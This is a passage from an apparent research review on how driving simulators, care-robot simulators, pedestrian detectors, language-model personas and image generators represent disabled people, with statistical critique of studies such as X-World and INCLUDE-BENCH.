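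Personal fine-tuning reduces this daily work but requires more effort at the start. Three hours of recording may be worthwhile for someone who will use the result every day, but it can exhaust a person who tires when speaking. Photo apps also take effort to use. Many of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed said that taking a good photograph was the hardest part. Tang and colleagues object that much research tries to improve blind people's photography when it could improve how models handle the photographs blind people already take.

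## Simulated disabled people in driving and care-robot research

Researchers cannot ask a wheelchair user to cross in front of a moving car to find out whether it will stop. For *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), researchers drove an electric van along a controlled route in Wisconsin and moved a pedestrian dummy across its path on a wheeled cart. A human driver controlled the brakes, and the researchers tested which of two paths their software would have chosen.

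Dangerous crossings are also rare. If one pedestrian in 200 used a wheelchair and one crossing in 1,000 ended in a near miss, a fleet of test cars would record a near miss with a wheelchair user about once in 200,000 crossings. In care-robot research, the robots are expensive and people with severe mobility limitations are hard to recruit. Researchers in both fields therefore use simulations, in which a collision hurts nobody. But someone has to choose a body and a way of moving for every simulated person.

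### The wheelchair user who travels backwards

Writers on disability and self-driving cars often retell a story about a friend of the inclusive-design specialist Jutta Treviranus. She calls him Adam in *Start Your Machine Learning Engines and Race to the Edge!* (Treviranus, 2017). He pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet, faster than most pedestrians walk, craning his neck to see behind him. His path can look erratic, but this is the most efficient way for him to get around independently.

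Moura (2022) gives a later account of the vehicle test in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief for a US disability rights organisation. In this account, a researcher showed a model images of a friend. The model did not recognise her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should proceed through the intersection, where it would have hit her. Moura calls this evidence anecdotal and cites a 2018 blog post by Treviranus. The friend is a woman in this account, unlike in the earlier one. Treviranus may have changed the details for privacy, or there may have been two friends.

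Other writers have broadened the story. Nonprofit Quarterly quotes Moura to support a general claim that self-driving cars detect people only if they move in an expected way. An unsigned study note, 1cademy's *Disability as an AI Outlier*, adds that later models, trained to recognise people in wheelchairs, chose to run the friend over with "greater confidence".

In Moura's version, the model does not detect a person at all, whereas in the study note, the later models recognise a wheelchair user but predict that she will move forwards. Direction matters much more for the second failure, because a single image of someone rolling backwards looks much like an image of someone facing the other way.

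Moura does not name the model or say how many images the researcher used. The brief also omits whether the model recognised the same woman when she moved forwards, so the backwards movement may not have caused the failure. The story is a plausible hypothesis about driving software, but these accounts lack the detail needed to repeat the test.

In October 2019, a Starship Technologies delivery robot at the University of Pittsburgh blocked a doctoral student in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement, and she had to wait in moving traffic. The company paused the service. Its robots routinely waited on kerb ramps before crossing. Better detection alone might not have helped her, because the robot was waiting where its developers had allowed it to wait.

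### X-World

In *X-World*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) added disabled pedestrians to CARLA, a free driving simulator that many researchers use. They designed 28 digital canes and wheelchairs, which they could attach to any of CARLA's 28 existing pedestrians. They set the pedestrians' movements by hand, including several ways of sweeping or tapping a cane.

The team recorded 40 hours of simulated traffic in five towns, under six combinations of weather and time of day. Four cameras surrounded a car, and two more showed the view from the pavement, as a delivery robot might see it. The resulting 72,000 images contain about 225,000 pedestrians, of whom 8% use wheelchairs and 11% use canes. The team used the simulator's depth and position data to calculate the outline of every person.

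They tested Mask R-CNN, a 2017 program that detects objects and traces their outlines. The table gives its average precision, calculated from the overlap of outlines instead of boxes. All versions were first trained on COCO. The 383 real images, mostly taken from YouTube videos, include 264 wheelchair users and 209 cane users.

| Test images | Extra training | Other pedestrians | Wheelchair users | Cane users |
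|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | None | 30.2 | 8.9 | 36.0 |
| Simulated | Simulated | 62.8 | 31.3 | 47.4 |
| Real | None | 48.8 | 22.5 | 69.0 |
| Real | Simulated | 9.2 | 5.1 | 19.9 |
| Real | Real | 39.0 | 28.2 | 57.6 |
| Real | Both | 38.5 | 30.3 | 55.7 |

In the simulator, training more than tripled the score for wheelchair users. But the score for other pedestrians rose by more points, so the gap grew from 21 points to more than 31. The score for cane users started above the score for other pedestrians and ended well below it. A developer could truthfully report that the program had improved for everyone, even though the gap had grown.

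The program trained on simulated streets did very badly on real ones. Part of the drop comes from a harder task, since the retrained program had to sort people into types while the original only had to find a person. The harder task cannot explain the whole drop, because the score for cars and other four-wheeled vehicles also fell, from 46.6 to 12.9. Simulated images were more useful as a supplement. Adding them to the real training images raised the score by about two points for wheelchair users but lowered it by about two for cane users. WheelPose's synthetic wheelchair users improved tracking in real photographs much more, so simulated data does not always transfer poorly.

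Zhang and colleagues also tested the program on mobility aids it had not seen in training. In an eight-category version of the task, its score for wheelchair users in new towns was 38.0. When the aids were also new, the score fell to 26.0, while the score for other pedestrians hardly changed. The program had evidently learned features specific to the wheelchairs in its training data, as well as features of wheelchairs in general. This agrees with Treviranus's argument about outliers, although the experiment varied the wheelchair's design, not its direction of travel.

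Canes themselves scored below 1 in every simulated test, despite the thousands of examples. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the program's poor representation of a cane's shape and context. The scoring rule probably contributed too. If a cane is three pixels wide and the program's outline is one pixel to the side, the two outlines share two of the four pixels of width they cover together. That overlap of 0.5 only just meets the loosest threshold, although it would locate the cane accurately enough for a car to avoid it easily.

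Newer detectors would probably score higher on these tests. A more lasting limitation is that the researchers based the movements on their own idea of how disabled people move, and they do not report asking any wheelchair or cane users to check them. The person in the wheelchair is also a standard CARLA pedestrian in a seated pose, so someone like Adam would appear in the simulated traffic only if a programmer had thought to include him.

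### Audits of pedestrian detectors

An audit on real street images avoids the problem of invented movement, but auditors have to label the groups they want to compare. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images labelled for gender, age and, in one dataset, skin tone. On average, the detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The overall gaps were only 1.19 points for gender and 0.44 for skin tone, though the detectors missed women more often than men at night.

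Li and colleagues list disability among the characteristics that fairness rules commonly protect, but they did not label it in their street images. They chose to label characteristics that annotators can identify in such images. Annotators can also identify many wheelchairs and white canes, though not most disabilities.

Their rules for choosing pedestrians might also have excluded some wheelchair users. They labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing hiding them. Someone whose head is 1.3 metres above the ground must be about a quarter closer to the camera than someone 1.7 metres tall to appear equally tall in the image.

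A later audit, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), examined how posture affected eight detectors, using 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people standing with their legs together, people with straight elbows and people seen from the side. Hidden joints in the lower body increased misses more than hidden joints in the head. For Cascade R-CNN, the detector with the fewest misses overall, a hidden right knee raised the miss rate by 6.8 percentage points at one confidence setting, while a hidden nose raised it by 2.5.

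This suggests one reason detectors might miss wheelchair users, whose knees and ankles are often behind a wheel. The evidence is only indirect, because a wheelchair also adds a large and distinctive object to the picture. The audit could not have tested the idea with its own categories, which depend on a hip, knee and ankle on each side. If either knee bends by more than 12 degrees, the software puts the person in the group that Khoshkdahan and colleagues treat as roughly equivalent to walking, so a wheelchair user seen from the side would usually count as walking.

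Testing how well detectors find wheelchair users would not require an enormous dataset. If a detector missed 26 of the 264 wheelchair users in X-World's real images, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would run from about 7% to 14%. That is precise enough to reveal a gap as large as the one for children, although X-World's images come from YouTube and may be easier for a detector than those from a car's camera.

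### Care robots

Care robots have to touch disabled people, not just avoid them as cars do. Assistive Gym, released in 2020, is a simulator for training robots to help a simulated person. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2022) built a more detailed alternative, RCareWorld. They say Assistive Gym makes its people from simple rigid shapes, with a skeleton but no muscles, and has no adapted homes or assistive devices. But they are comparing it with their own simulator, and Assistive Gym has at least one feature they don't describe in RCareWorld, the ability to simulate involuntary movements.

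RCareWorld includes 16 houses, with three versions of each room. The first has no adaptations, the second has some, and the third is as barrier-free as possible, with features such as wide doorways and space for a wheelchair user's knees under the counters. Researchers can add hoists, transfer boards and hospital beds.

The simulated care recipients use SMPL-X, a later model in the SMPL family. Ye and colleagues adjusted it to match six real people with different disabilities, including a stroke, cerebral palsy and spinal cord injuries. Their measurements come from *SPARCS* (Madan, Jenamani and colleagues, 2022), which uses invented names for the six people.

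Each joint has an active range, which is how far the person can move it themselves, and a passive range, which is how far a caregiver can move it for them. A robot that lifts someone's arm has to work from the passive range, while one that holds out a fork and waits has to work from the active range, because the person must reach the food themselves.

Madan and colleagues tested how much this information helps, using the neck measurements of a woman they call Natalia, who has a spinal cord injury and can move her neck only partially. They compared three ways for a simulated robot to choose where to offer food:

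- at one fixed position within her reach;
- at positions suitable for someone with full neck mobility;
- at positions within Natalia's own active range.

The third method always found a workable path and required the least neck movement. The second method, the clearest example of a default body, did worse even though the robot had data on which way Natalia was facing. The test's design partly explains this result, since a robot given someone's limits will be better at staying within them. The result still shows that one set of clinical measurements can replace a default without any retraining.

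Other parts of RCareWorld's bodies are less personal. Ye and colleagues chose each person's body shape at random and set the weight of each body part as a standard percentage of total weight, so someone whose paralysed legs have lost muscle would get legs that are too heavy. They also converted therapists' strength grades linearly into muscle force. These grades are subjective and only rank strength, so a muscle with half the grade may have much less than half the force.

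The man whom Madan and colleagues call Morgan has occasional spasms, and his bathroom is so small that his limbs can hit the walls while someone is bathing him. Ye and colleagues also describe no simulated spasms in RCareWorld, so a robot could learn to bathe a simulated Morgan without encountering a danger his caregivers watch for.

Clinicians and care recipients contributed more to these projects than to X-World. Nine occupational therapists described how a human caregiver would handle 19 situations, and therapists also helped design RCareWorld's six robot tasks. Madan and colleagues asked eight care recipients and two caregivers which problems robots still need to solve. One was that a person who steers a robot with a joystick may lose sight of the joystick while the robot pulls a T-shirt over their head, a problem that a table of joint ranges would not show.

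Even so, non-disabled people played some of the disabled people's roles. Medical professionals without disabilities acted out the six care recipients' abilities on video, and someone pretending to be Natalia ate the food in the robot demonstration. To test bathing on a real person, Ye and colleagues recruited someone with body dimensions similar to Natalia's, and they do not mention any disability. The robot wiped the person's arm successfully in four of five trials, not counting times when the camera failed to locate its markers. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 96%. The test shows that a movement learned in simulation can work on a human arm, but not that it would be comfortable or safe for Natalia.

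### Language models in place of disabled participants

Some researchers simulate a disabled person's opinions instead of a body. They ask a language model to try a website or comment on a design as a particular kind of user, known as a persona. *Building Better AI Agents* (2024) argues for personas in general because they are cheap, they spare researchers the difficulty of recruiting particular groups, and their answers have closely matched those of human participants in some social science experiments.

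A persona could reproduce the majority's answers almost perfectly and still be wrong about most people who use a screen reader, because a small group has little effect on how closely the persona matches the general population. An average error rate can be low despite frequent errors for a small group for the same reason.

*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) cites research in which language models refused questions that mentioned disability more often than neutral questions, and gave more negative, more stereotyped and less accurate answers to them. A researcher who wants a disabled persona normally has to mention the disability in the prompt, so the same distortions could affect everything the persona says.

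This evidence is indirect. A direct test would give the same faulty website to disabled people and to matching personas, then compare the problems each group found. The comparison should count the problems the personas invented as well as those they missed, because a developer might spend weeks fixing a barrier that nobody has encountered.

Accessibility researchers often lack answers from real disabled people to compare with simulated ones. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) reviewed how researchers evaluate tools that use language models to make websites accessible. Many relied on themselves, students or developers, often as stand-ins for users, and fewer involved accessibility experts or disabled people. If developers check a simulated disabled person's answers against their own expectations, the two may match because both are wrong in the same way.

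Personas can also make a real problem more vivid. *Bridging the Interpretation Gap in Accessibility Testing* (2026) presents a tool that turns technical reports of accessibility faults into stories about particular disabled users. A developer may take an unlabelled button more seriously after reading about someone who could not pay a bill because of it. Although the fault is real, a language model made up the person's reaction, which developers could mistake for evidence of what disabled people feel.

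Exercises in which designers wear a blindfold or sit in a wheelchair for an hour carry a similar risk. *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024) compares them to using language models as research participants, which it objects to, and warns that inaccurate versions of a community's experiences can distress its members. According to *NeuroDivSim* (2026), such exercises can lower people's opinion of what disabled people can do. NeuroDivSim itself is a design tool that uses a language model to list assumptions about how someone might use an interface, rather than to speak as a neurodivergent person, so a designer can see and correct them.

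Researchers can also leave the judging to disabled people. *Accessibility Scout* (2025) had a language model list possible barriers in pictures of places, once with a description of a wheelchair user's abilities and once without. Six daily wheelchair users, who had written the descriptions, then said which list they preferred.

### Testing one change at a time

In a simulator, a researcher could put the same figure at the same crossing on foot, in a wheelchair moving forwards and in a wheelchair moving backwards, a comparison that would be impossible on a real street. By recording what the software detected and where it predicted the figure would go, the researcher could separate the two failures in the stories about Treviranus's friend.

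The researcher would still have to decide how the figure moves. Reversing an ordinary wheelchair animation would produce a smooth, straight path, with no feet pushing against the ground and no turned head. Software could pass a test using this figure and still fail to predict Adam's path. The designer would have replaced a default pedestrian with a guess about how a wheelchair user moves, and that guess might be harder to question because the software had passed a disability test.

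Moura therefore wants standards that prevent developers from substituting synthetic data for better data about disabled people. Such standards could still allow developers to use simulation to look for failures. A detector may fail in a simulator because the graphics are unrealistic, so developers need to check the failure on real images. They also need to check passes. Filming Adam on a closed street, with his consent and no moving cars, would let developers test against his actual movements without endangering anyone.

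## Prompt tests of image generators

Researchers can find out which bodies an image generator draws by default, even though no programmer chooses them. They run the same prompt many times and count what appears.

Prompt tests have found three failures. Disabled people seldom appear unless the prompt asks for them. When the prompt does ask, the image often uses a wheelchair or a blindfold to represent disability in general. A generator may also fail to draw a specific body, such as a woman with one hand, even when the prompt describes it exactly. Fixing one failure can make another worse. For example, a developer who added wheelchairs to random pictures of "a person" would make disabled people appear more often but reinforce the wheelchair as the symbol of disability.

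### Absence from ordinary prompts

WIRED's *OpenAI's Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025) reports a test of 25 prompts, each used to make ten videos with the video generator Sora. When a prompt did not specify the person's appearance, no one in the videos was visibly disabled. Ten videos are too few to prove much about one prompt. If one person in 50 had a visible disability, a group of ten randomly chosen people would include no such person 82% of the time. It would take about 150 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

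Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, ran a far larger test called INCLUDE-BENCH. It has 44 basic prompts. One is "photo of a person", 12 add an age, gender or ethnicity, 12 add a place such as a museum, and 19 add an activity such as reading a book. Each has a baseline version that does not mention disability and seven versions that describe the person as disabled, impaired, mobility impaired, blind, deaf, deafblind or mute, which makes 352 prompts in total. The team ran each prompt 20 times on each of 17 generators, 15 of them open-source, and collected 119,680 images.

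The generated images very rarely showed wheelchairs unless the prompt suggested them. The researchers used one program to cut out the largest person in each image and another to caption the cut-outs. They also sorted the cut-outs into ten clusters of similar pictures. In one cluster, the captions most often mention a wheelchair, a man and old age. Prompts containing "mobility impaired", "disabled" or "impaired" produced 98% of its images. The other five versions of the prompt, including the baseline, produced five-eighths of the dataset but only 2% of this cluster. In a similar cluster of women, the same three wordings produced 90% of the images.

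### Wheelchairs and blindfolds

The table shows six of the ten clusters, described by their most common caption words and settings. The CLIP score measures how well the images match a prompt that mentions the disability, and the Vendi score measures how varied the images are.

| Cluster | Share of images | CLIP score | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older men in wheelchairs | 12.1% | 0.24 | 1.96 |
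| Older women in wheelchairs, often smiling | 10.4% | 0.22 | 1.96 |
| Men, often with blindfolds | 13.6% | 0.20 | 2.69 |
| Men walking, commuting or visiting a museum | 9.1% | 0.20 | 2.86 |
| Women cooking, cleaning or feeding a baby | 7.7% | 0.16 | 2.22 |
| Young men with glasses, studying or working | 5.7% | 0.16 | 2.05 |

These percentages allow a rough estimate of how often each wording led to a wheelchair. "Mobility impaired" produced 47% of the men's wheelchair cluster and 43% of the women's, and it accounts for one-eighth (12.5%) of all images. The share of "mobility impaired" images in the two clusters is therefore

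(12.1% × 47% + 10.4% × 43%) ÷ 12.5% ≈ 81%

The same calculation gives 73% for "disabled" but only 15% for "impaired". A few images in these clusters may have no wheelchair, and some in other clusters may have one, but that can't explain such a large gap between the two words. A test that used only one of them would have given a misleading picture of the generators' output.

The prompts for "blind" and "deafblind" produced more than half of the blindfold cluster. Sighted people wear blindfolds to imitate blindness, so this symbol is inaccurate as well as narrow, unlike the wheelchair, which many disabled people do use. Men in wheelchairs appeared more often in parks, at sports or on the way to work, while women in wheelchairs appeared more often at home, reading or cleaning.

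### The appearance ratio

Lichtenberg and colleagues used an image-captioning model, Qwen3-VL, to estimate the age, gender and ethnicity of each person. They then calculated an appearance ratio for each combination:

*R* = share of the images for one disability wording ÷ share of the baseline images

Older white women had the highest ratio, appearing 19.62 times as often in images for "mobility impaired" as in the baseline images. They must therefore have appeared in at most about 5.1% of the baseline images. With the same wording, older white men appeared 9.37 times as often as in the baseline, young white women less than a quarter as often (0.22), and young Asian men a tenth as often (0.10). The wording "mute" hardly changed how often older white women appeared (0.92).

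Some increase with age is realistic. WHO estimates imply that the share of people over 60 is a little more than twice as high among disabled people as in the whole population. The ratio is probably higher for mobility impairments, but is unlikely to be anywhere near 20.

A ratio can also be high because the baseline pictures show too few older people. Suppose older white women were 4% of the real population and 12% of people with mobility impairments, a ratio of 3. A generator that drew them in the correct 12% of its "mobility impaired" pictures, but in only 1% of its pictures of "a person", would have a ratio of 12. This is probably a problem, since WIRED found that most of the people in Sora's videos looked between 18 and 40. The ratio can't separate the effect of drawing disabled people too old from the effect of drawing other people too young. Qwen3-VL may also have treated a wheelchair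 as a sign of age.

### Measuring diversity, warmth and competence

The Vendi score estimates how many distinct kinds of picture a set contains. Researchers measure the similarity of every pair of images, arrange the results in a grid and divide by the number of images. They then find the grid's eigenvalues, numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the variation is spread. If λ stands for each eigenvalue in turn, the score is

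exp(−Σ λ log λ)

A set of 20 images would score 1 if they were all identical and 20 if they had nothing in common. Ten copies of one picture and ten of a completely different one would score 2. Real photographs of people always have a lot in common, which is why none of the ten clusters scored above 2.86. Two images with a similarity of 0.9, for example, would score only 1.22.

Lichtenberg and colleagues conclude that generators produce less diverse images when they match the prompt more closely. The wheelchair clusters fit this conclusion well, with the highest CLIP scores and the lowest diversity. The blindfold cluster does not fit, because it was the third most varied of the ten. The images of young men studying, which showed no wheelchairs, were nearly as uniform as those of people with wheelchairs.

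The warmth-competence score is based on a theory in psychology, the stereotype content model, which holds that people judge social groups mainly by how friendly and how able they seem. Surveys usually find that people see disabled people as warm but less competent. To calculate the score for warmth, the team used CLIP to convert positive descriptions such as "friendly" and negative ones such as "cold" into lists of numbers. They averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other, which gives a direction from cold to warm. If **p** and **n** are the two averages and **i** is the list for an image, the image's score is

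**i** · (**p** − **n**) ÷ ‖**p** − **n**‖

A higher score means the image lies further in the warm direction. The competence score works the same way, using words such as "smart" and "lazy".

Images for "mobility impaired", "disabled" and "impaired" had the lowest scores for both warmth and competence. Adding an activity to the prompt raised their competence scores most. The low warmth scores differ from the usual survey results but agree with some experiments that measure people's automatic associations.

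An image may score as cold because the generator drew a sad man in a grey corridor, or because CLIP associates wheelchairs with coldness whatever the person is doing. Researchers could separate these explanations by editing a wheelchair into a picture of someone laughing with friends and checking whether the score falls.

### Earlier and smaller tests

Wheelchairs appeared even more often in images from an older generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted to check, on a larger scale, what disabled people had told Mack and colleagues in focus groups. They made 100 images for each of six prompts and used an object detector to list the objects in them. Nearly all the images of "a person with a disability" contained a wheelchair. "Cerebral palsy" mostly produced boys, and "a chronic illness" often produced people in hospital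 beds with their faces covered.

Abdel Magid and colleagues then reduced the number of wheelchairs with a negative prompt, a list of things to leave out. At each step, this kind of generator makes one prediction from the prompt and another from empty text, then exaggerates the difference between the two. If the user replaces the empty text with "wheelchair", every step moves the picture away from wheelchairs. A negative prompt is easy to use, but it does not specify what to draw instead, so the generator may draw a person with no disability at all.

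Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested two newer generators, SDXL and DALL·E 3, in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*. With each generator, they made 100 images of "a person with a disability" and 100 for each of three specific prompts. The table gives the average similarity between the general and specific images, as measured by CLIP.

| Generator | Person with mobility impairment | Blind person | Deaf person |
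|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| DALL·E 3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Both generators' general images scored as most similar to images of mobility impairment. Matching lighting or backgrounds can also raise these scores, so Tian and colleagues use them only for comparison. The scores do not measure what share of the images contained a wheelchair.

That may explain an apparent conflict with *Disability Portrayals in Artificial Intelligence Text-to-Image Generation* (Ertman, 2025). Ertman made 50 DALL·E 3 images for each of four prompts and found "a wide diversity of disabilities" among the images of a "person with a disability". Images can be varied and still resemble mobility impairment most on average. The range was narrower in medical settings. For "patient with a disability", 70% of the images showed a physical disability. For "doctor with a disability", 92% showed a disabled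 doctor. Of those doctors, 94% had a physical disability and the rest had a sensory one.

### When automatic and human ratings disagree

Tian and colleagues also compared the mood of images of people with depression, anxiety disorders and bipolar disorder. One program answered questions about each image, and another classed the answers as negative, neutral or positive. By this method, 99% of the SDXL images and 88% of the DALL·E 3 images had a negative overall mood.

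Three people then looked at 30 pairs of images, one from each generator, and chose the more negative image in each pair. Counting one repeated pair, they chose DALL·E 3's image 66 times and SDXL's 27 times, which reversed the automatic result. Much of the margin came from one rater, who chose DALL·E 3 in 27 of 31 cases. The other two chose it 19 and 20 times, which could easily be chance.

Tian and colleagues argue that the program concentrated on faces and missed DALL·E 3's dark rooms and isolated figures. This cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the questions was about the background, and the answers were negative about equally often for both generators. Both results could also be right, because the program counted how many images were negative, while the raters compared how negative they were. A generator could produce fewer negative images but make them much bleaker.

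Tian and colleagues suggest that filtering training data and varying the people in generated images can exaggerate some stereotypes. They base this on a comparison of DALL·E 3 with SDXL, whose developers had done less of both. The two generators differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that these measures have this effect.

In a separate comparison, the raters judged images of mental disorders more negative than images of physical or sensory disabilities in 46 of 48 cases for SDXL and 41 of 48 for DALL·E 3. Part of that difference is reasonable, since low mood is a symptom of depression, but a generator that always shows people with depression alone in a dark room omits the times they go to work and meet friends. Tian and colleagues did not screen the raters for disability, so the ratings cannot show how people with these conditions would judge the images.

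### Current image and video models

In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) tested more recent generators, including GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro. Each of their 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, described two people without specifying which had a particular role. For example, one prompt featured a blind person and a nurse, and the researchers checked which of them the picture showed relying on others. They classed each picture as biased if it followed the stereotype, counter-biased if it reversed it, and neutral if it did neither.

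Across the four commercial generators, 25.9% of photographs were biased. The rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for four-panel comics. Park and colleagues conclude that some biases appear in stories but not in photographs.

Their figures for Nano Banana 2 suggest a less alarming explanation, which is that more comics than photographs were biased because fewer comics were neutral. With English prompts, the model made 12 biased photographs, 7 counter-biased ones and 50 neutral ones. It made 31 biased comics, 25 counter-biased ones and only 13 neutral ones. Among the pictures that were not neutral, the biased share fell from 63% for photographs to 55% for comics. A comic has to show who did what, so it has fewer ways to stay neutral, and this alone would produce more biased pictures.

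These figures combine disability with six other categories, so they do not show how often the generators stereotype disabled people. In the pictures, the generators used headphones to indicate autism and purple hair to indicate mental illness. Some autistic people wear headphones to block out noise, but purple hair is not a sign of mental illness. When a comic or storyboard showed a blind person relying on others, it was usually for everyday tasks.

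Park and colleagues also used three of the situations to make 24 videos with Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1. In the videos about relying on others, the nurse was the dependent person more often than the blind person, so the main stereotype did not appear, but other assumptions did. The nurse tended to need a supervisor's help at work, while the blind person needed help to make coffee, cook or walk down the street. The blind person still had sunglasses and a white cane.

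In WIRED's earlier test of Sora, all ten videos of "a disabled person" showed someone in a wheelchair, and none of the wheelchairs was moving. Sora's titles for the videos often included a word such as "inspiring", although the people were not doing anything remarkable. With only ten videos, the true share showing a wheelchair could be as low as 72%. Neither Park and colleagues nor Lichtenberg and colleagues give a comparable figure for the newest commercial generators, so it is unclear how much less often these show wheelchairs.

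### Bodies that generators do not draw

An image generator may still produce a typical body when a user describes an unusual one in detail, as ChatGPT did for the former Paralympic swimmer Jess Smith. In a test by Abdel Magid and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.1 responded to "a limb difference" with images of people in shorts, often holding what looked like branches. The researchers think the branches may have been badly drawn crutches.

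The problem also affects pictures of animals and objects. In November 2024, the computer scientist Ernest Davis asked GPT-4o for 17 pictures, most of them of animals or objects with unusual parts (Davis, 2024, *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*). Davis gave it three attempts at each picture and explained its mistakes between attempts, but it failed on 11. When asked for a rabbit with four ears, it drew only two, which grew larger with each attempt. It also failed to remove the bridge from a violin and the wheels from a bicycle.

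In a report with the same title, Davis (2025) repeated the prompts in July 2025, after OpenAI had given GPT-4o a new image generator. The new generator failed on only four of the 11, and on one new prompt. It drew the rabbit and the violin correctly at the first attempt. But when asked for an aeroplane with an eagle's wings in place of its own, it drew both pairs, a mistake similar to drawing a running blade next to a complete leg.

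Davis had one conversation per prompt, and no prompt was about a disabled person, so these tests cannot measure how often a generator would draw a missing hand correctly. They show that a failure can disappear within months, so an old example is poor evidence about a new generator. The July 2025 rerun is the latest image test Davis lists in *Reports on Informal Experiments*.

Before making the synthetic training images for ProPose, Qi and colleagues tested whether six image editors could change the pose of people with prostheses or residual limbs in real photographs. They reviewed 100 results from each editor.

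| Image editor | Pose clearly changed | Prosthesis or residual limb preserved | Serious visual faults | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 100% | 96% | 4% | 80% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 100% | 88% | 12% | 72% |
| GPT Image 2 | 36% | 100% | 8% | 36% |
| Seedream | 36% | 56% | 4% | 16% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 28% | 28% | 52% | 12% |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 20% | 20% | 72% | 8% |

GPT Image 2 got a perfect score for preservation, but it left the pose more or less unchanged in 64 of the 100 images, and an editor that changes nothing will always preserve a prosthesis. Nano Banana 2 came closest to solving the problem, because it changed every pose and still kept 96% of the limbs as they were.

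Every percentage in the table is a multiple of four, which would be very unlikely with 100 independent images. The researchers may have made four versions of each of 25 photographs, or judged 25 images and scaled up the result. If there were only 25 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for Nano Banana 2's 96% would be about 80% to 99%.

The screening also made the task look easier than it was. Qi and colleagues rejected 28% of Nano Banana Pro's images in this test but about 62% when they used it to build the full dataset, for which they deliberately requested more of the rare prostheses, such as artificial elbows, which may be harder to draw. An image editor also starts with a photograph that shows the limb, while a text prompt alone gives a generator much less information.

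Image generators can also give a disability to the wrong person. In the fourth prompt, Ertman asked DALL·E 3 for a doctor with a disability and a patient without one. Of the 50 images, 64% showed a doctor without a disability and 70% showed a patient with one. Given the sample size, the true rate of non-disabled doctors could be anywhere from about 50% to 76%.

A stereotype that disabled people are patients could explain this result, but generators also sometimes attach a description to the wrong thing. When WIRED asked Sora for "a white person running", four of the ten videos showed a Black runner in white clothes. Ertman did not include the opposite prompt, a doctor without a disability and a patient with one. If DALL·E 3 had followed that prompt much more reliably, the stereotype would be the better explanation.

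Software that builds an avatar from a 3D body template can give users more control than a prompt, but only within the template's limits. *Toward Inclusive Avatar Design with Limb Differences Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes DreamAble, which creates avatars with limb differences from written descriptions. DreamAble covers only arms and, like AJAHR, cannot freely set the length of a residual limb, even if the user describes it exactly.

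### CLIP as a grader

Selecting pictures by CLIP score will strengthen the stereotype if CLIP scores wheelchairs higher than other signs of disability. Suppose a generator puts a wheelchair in half of its pictures of "a disabled person", and those pictures always score higher than the rest. Keeping the higher-scoring of two pictures would raise the share with wheelchairs to 75%, and keeping the highest-scoring of four would raise it to 94%, without any change to the generator.

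INCLUDE-BENCH gives some reason to worry about this, since the wheelchair clusters had the highest CLIP scores. Lichtenberg and colleagues say the blindfold cluster also had one of the highest, but its score of 0.20 was no higher than the score for the men walking, commuting or visiting museums. The clusters also came from different mixtures of prompts. CLIP might match any picture of a mobility impairment to its prompt more closely than any picture of deafness, simply because deafness is harder to see.

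A fairer test would score many pictures against the single prompt "a disabled person". Some would show wheelchair users, and others would show people with a prosthetic arm, a hearing aid or no visible sign of disability. Massiceti and colleagues found that CLIP is worse at matching disability objects to their names than it is with other objects, which suggests that an accurate picture of someone with a white cane might score badly.

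CLIP also influenced most of the other results in INCLUDE-BENCH, because Lichtenberg and colleagues used it to measure diversity, warmth and competence. To help check for bias from CLIP's training on captions, they repeated the diversity measurement with DINO, a model that learns from images alone. Isolating the person from the rest of the image could also distort the results, because this usually keeps a wheelchair that someone is sitting in but may remove a guide dog walking ahead. The dataset was too large for disabled people to label, but the researchers plan to involve them in later work.

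### Disabilities that do not show

Lichtenberg and colleagues left out cognitive and intellectual disabilities because these are harder to see. Tian and colleagues likewise left chronic illness and some mental health conditions out of their similarity test. These exclusions make the tests practical, but they also limit them to measuring how generators depict disabilities with recognisable signs, which are the easiest to represent with a symbol such as a wheelchair.

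Even among the disabilities they included, a correct picture may show no sign of disability. Many deaf people look like anyone else in a photograph, so a generator that draws a woman with no visible sign of deafness for "a deaf woman reading a book" has not necessarily made a mistake. Lichtenberg and colleagues, however, write that generators sometimes confuse sensory disabilities with no impairment, because the images end up in the same clusters. If developers treat such pictures as errors and train the generator to avoid them, it may add a large hearing aid or exaggerated hand gestures to every deaf person.

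The same problem arises with "a person with autism". A picture of an ordinary man may be useless to a user illustrating an article, because readers cannot tell what it has to do with autism. The headphones solve that problem by using one habit of some autistic people to represent all of them. A caption could make the connection without changing the man's appearance.

### What share of wheelchairs would be right?

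One possible standard is the share of disabled people who use wheelchairs. According to US figures that Lichtenberg and colleagues cite, 28.7% of adults have a disability and 12.2% have a mobility impairment. Even if everyone with a mobility impairment used a wheelchair, at most about 43% of pictures of disabled adults should show one. The true figure is much lower, since many of these people use a cane or no aid. By this standard, both the 73% estimated from INCLUDE-BENCH and the nearly 100% from Stable Diffusion 2.1 are far too high.

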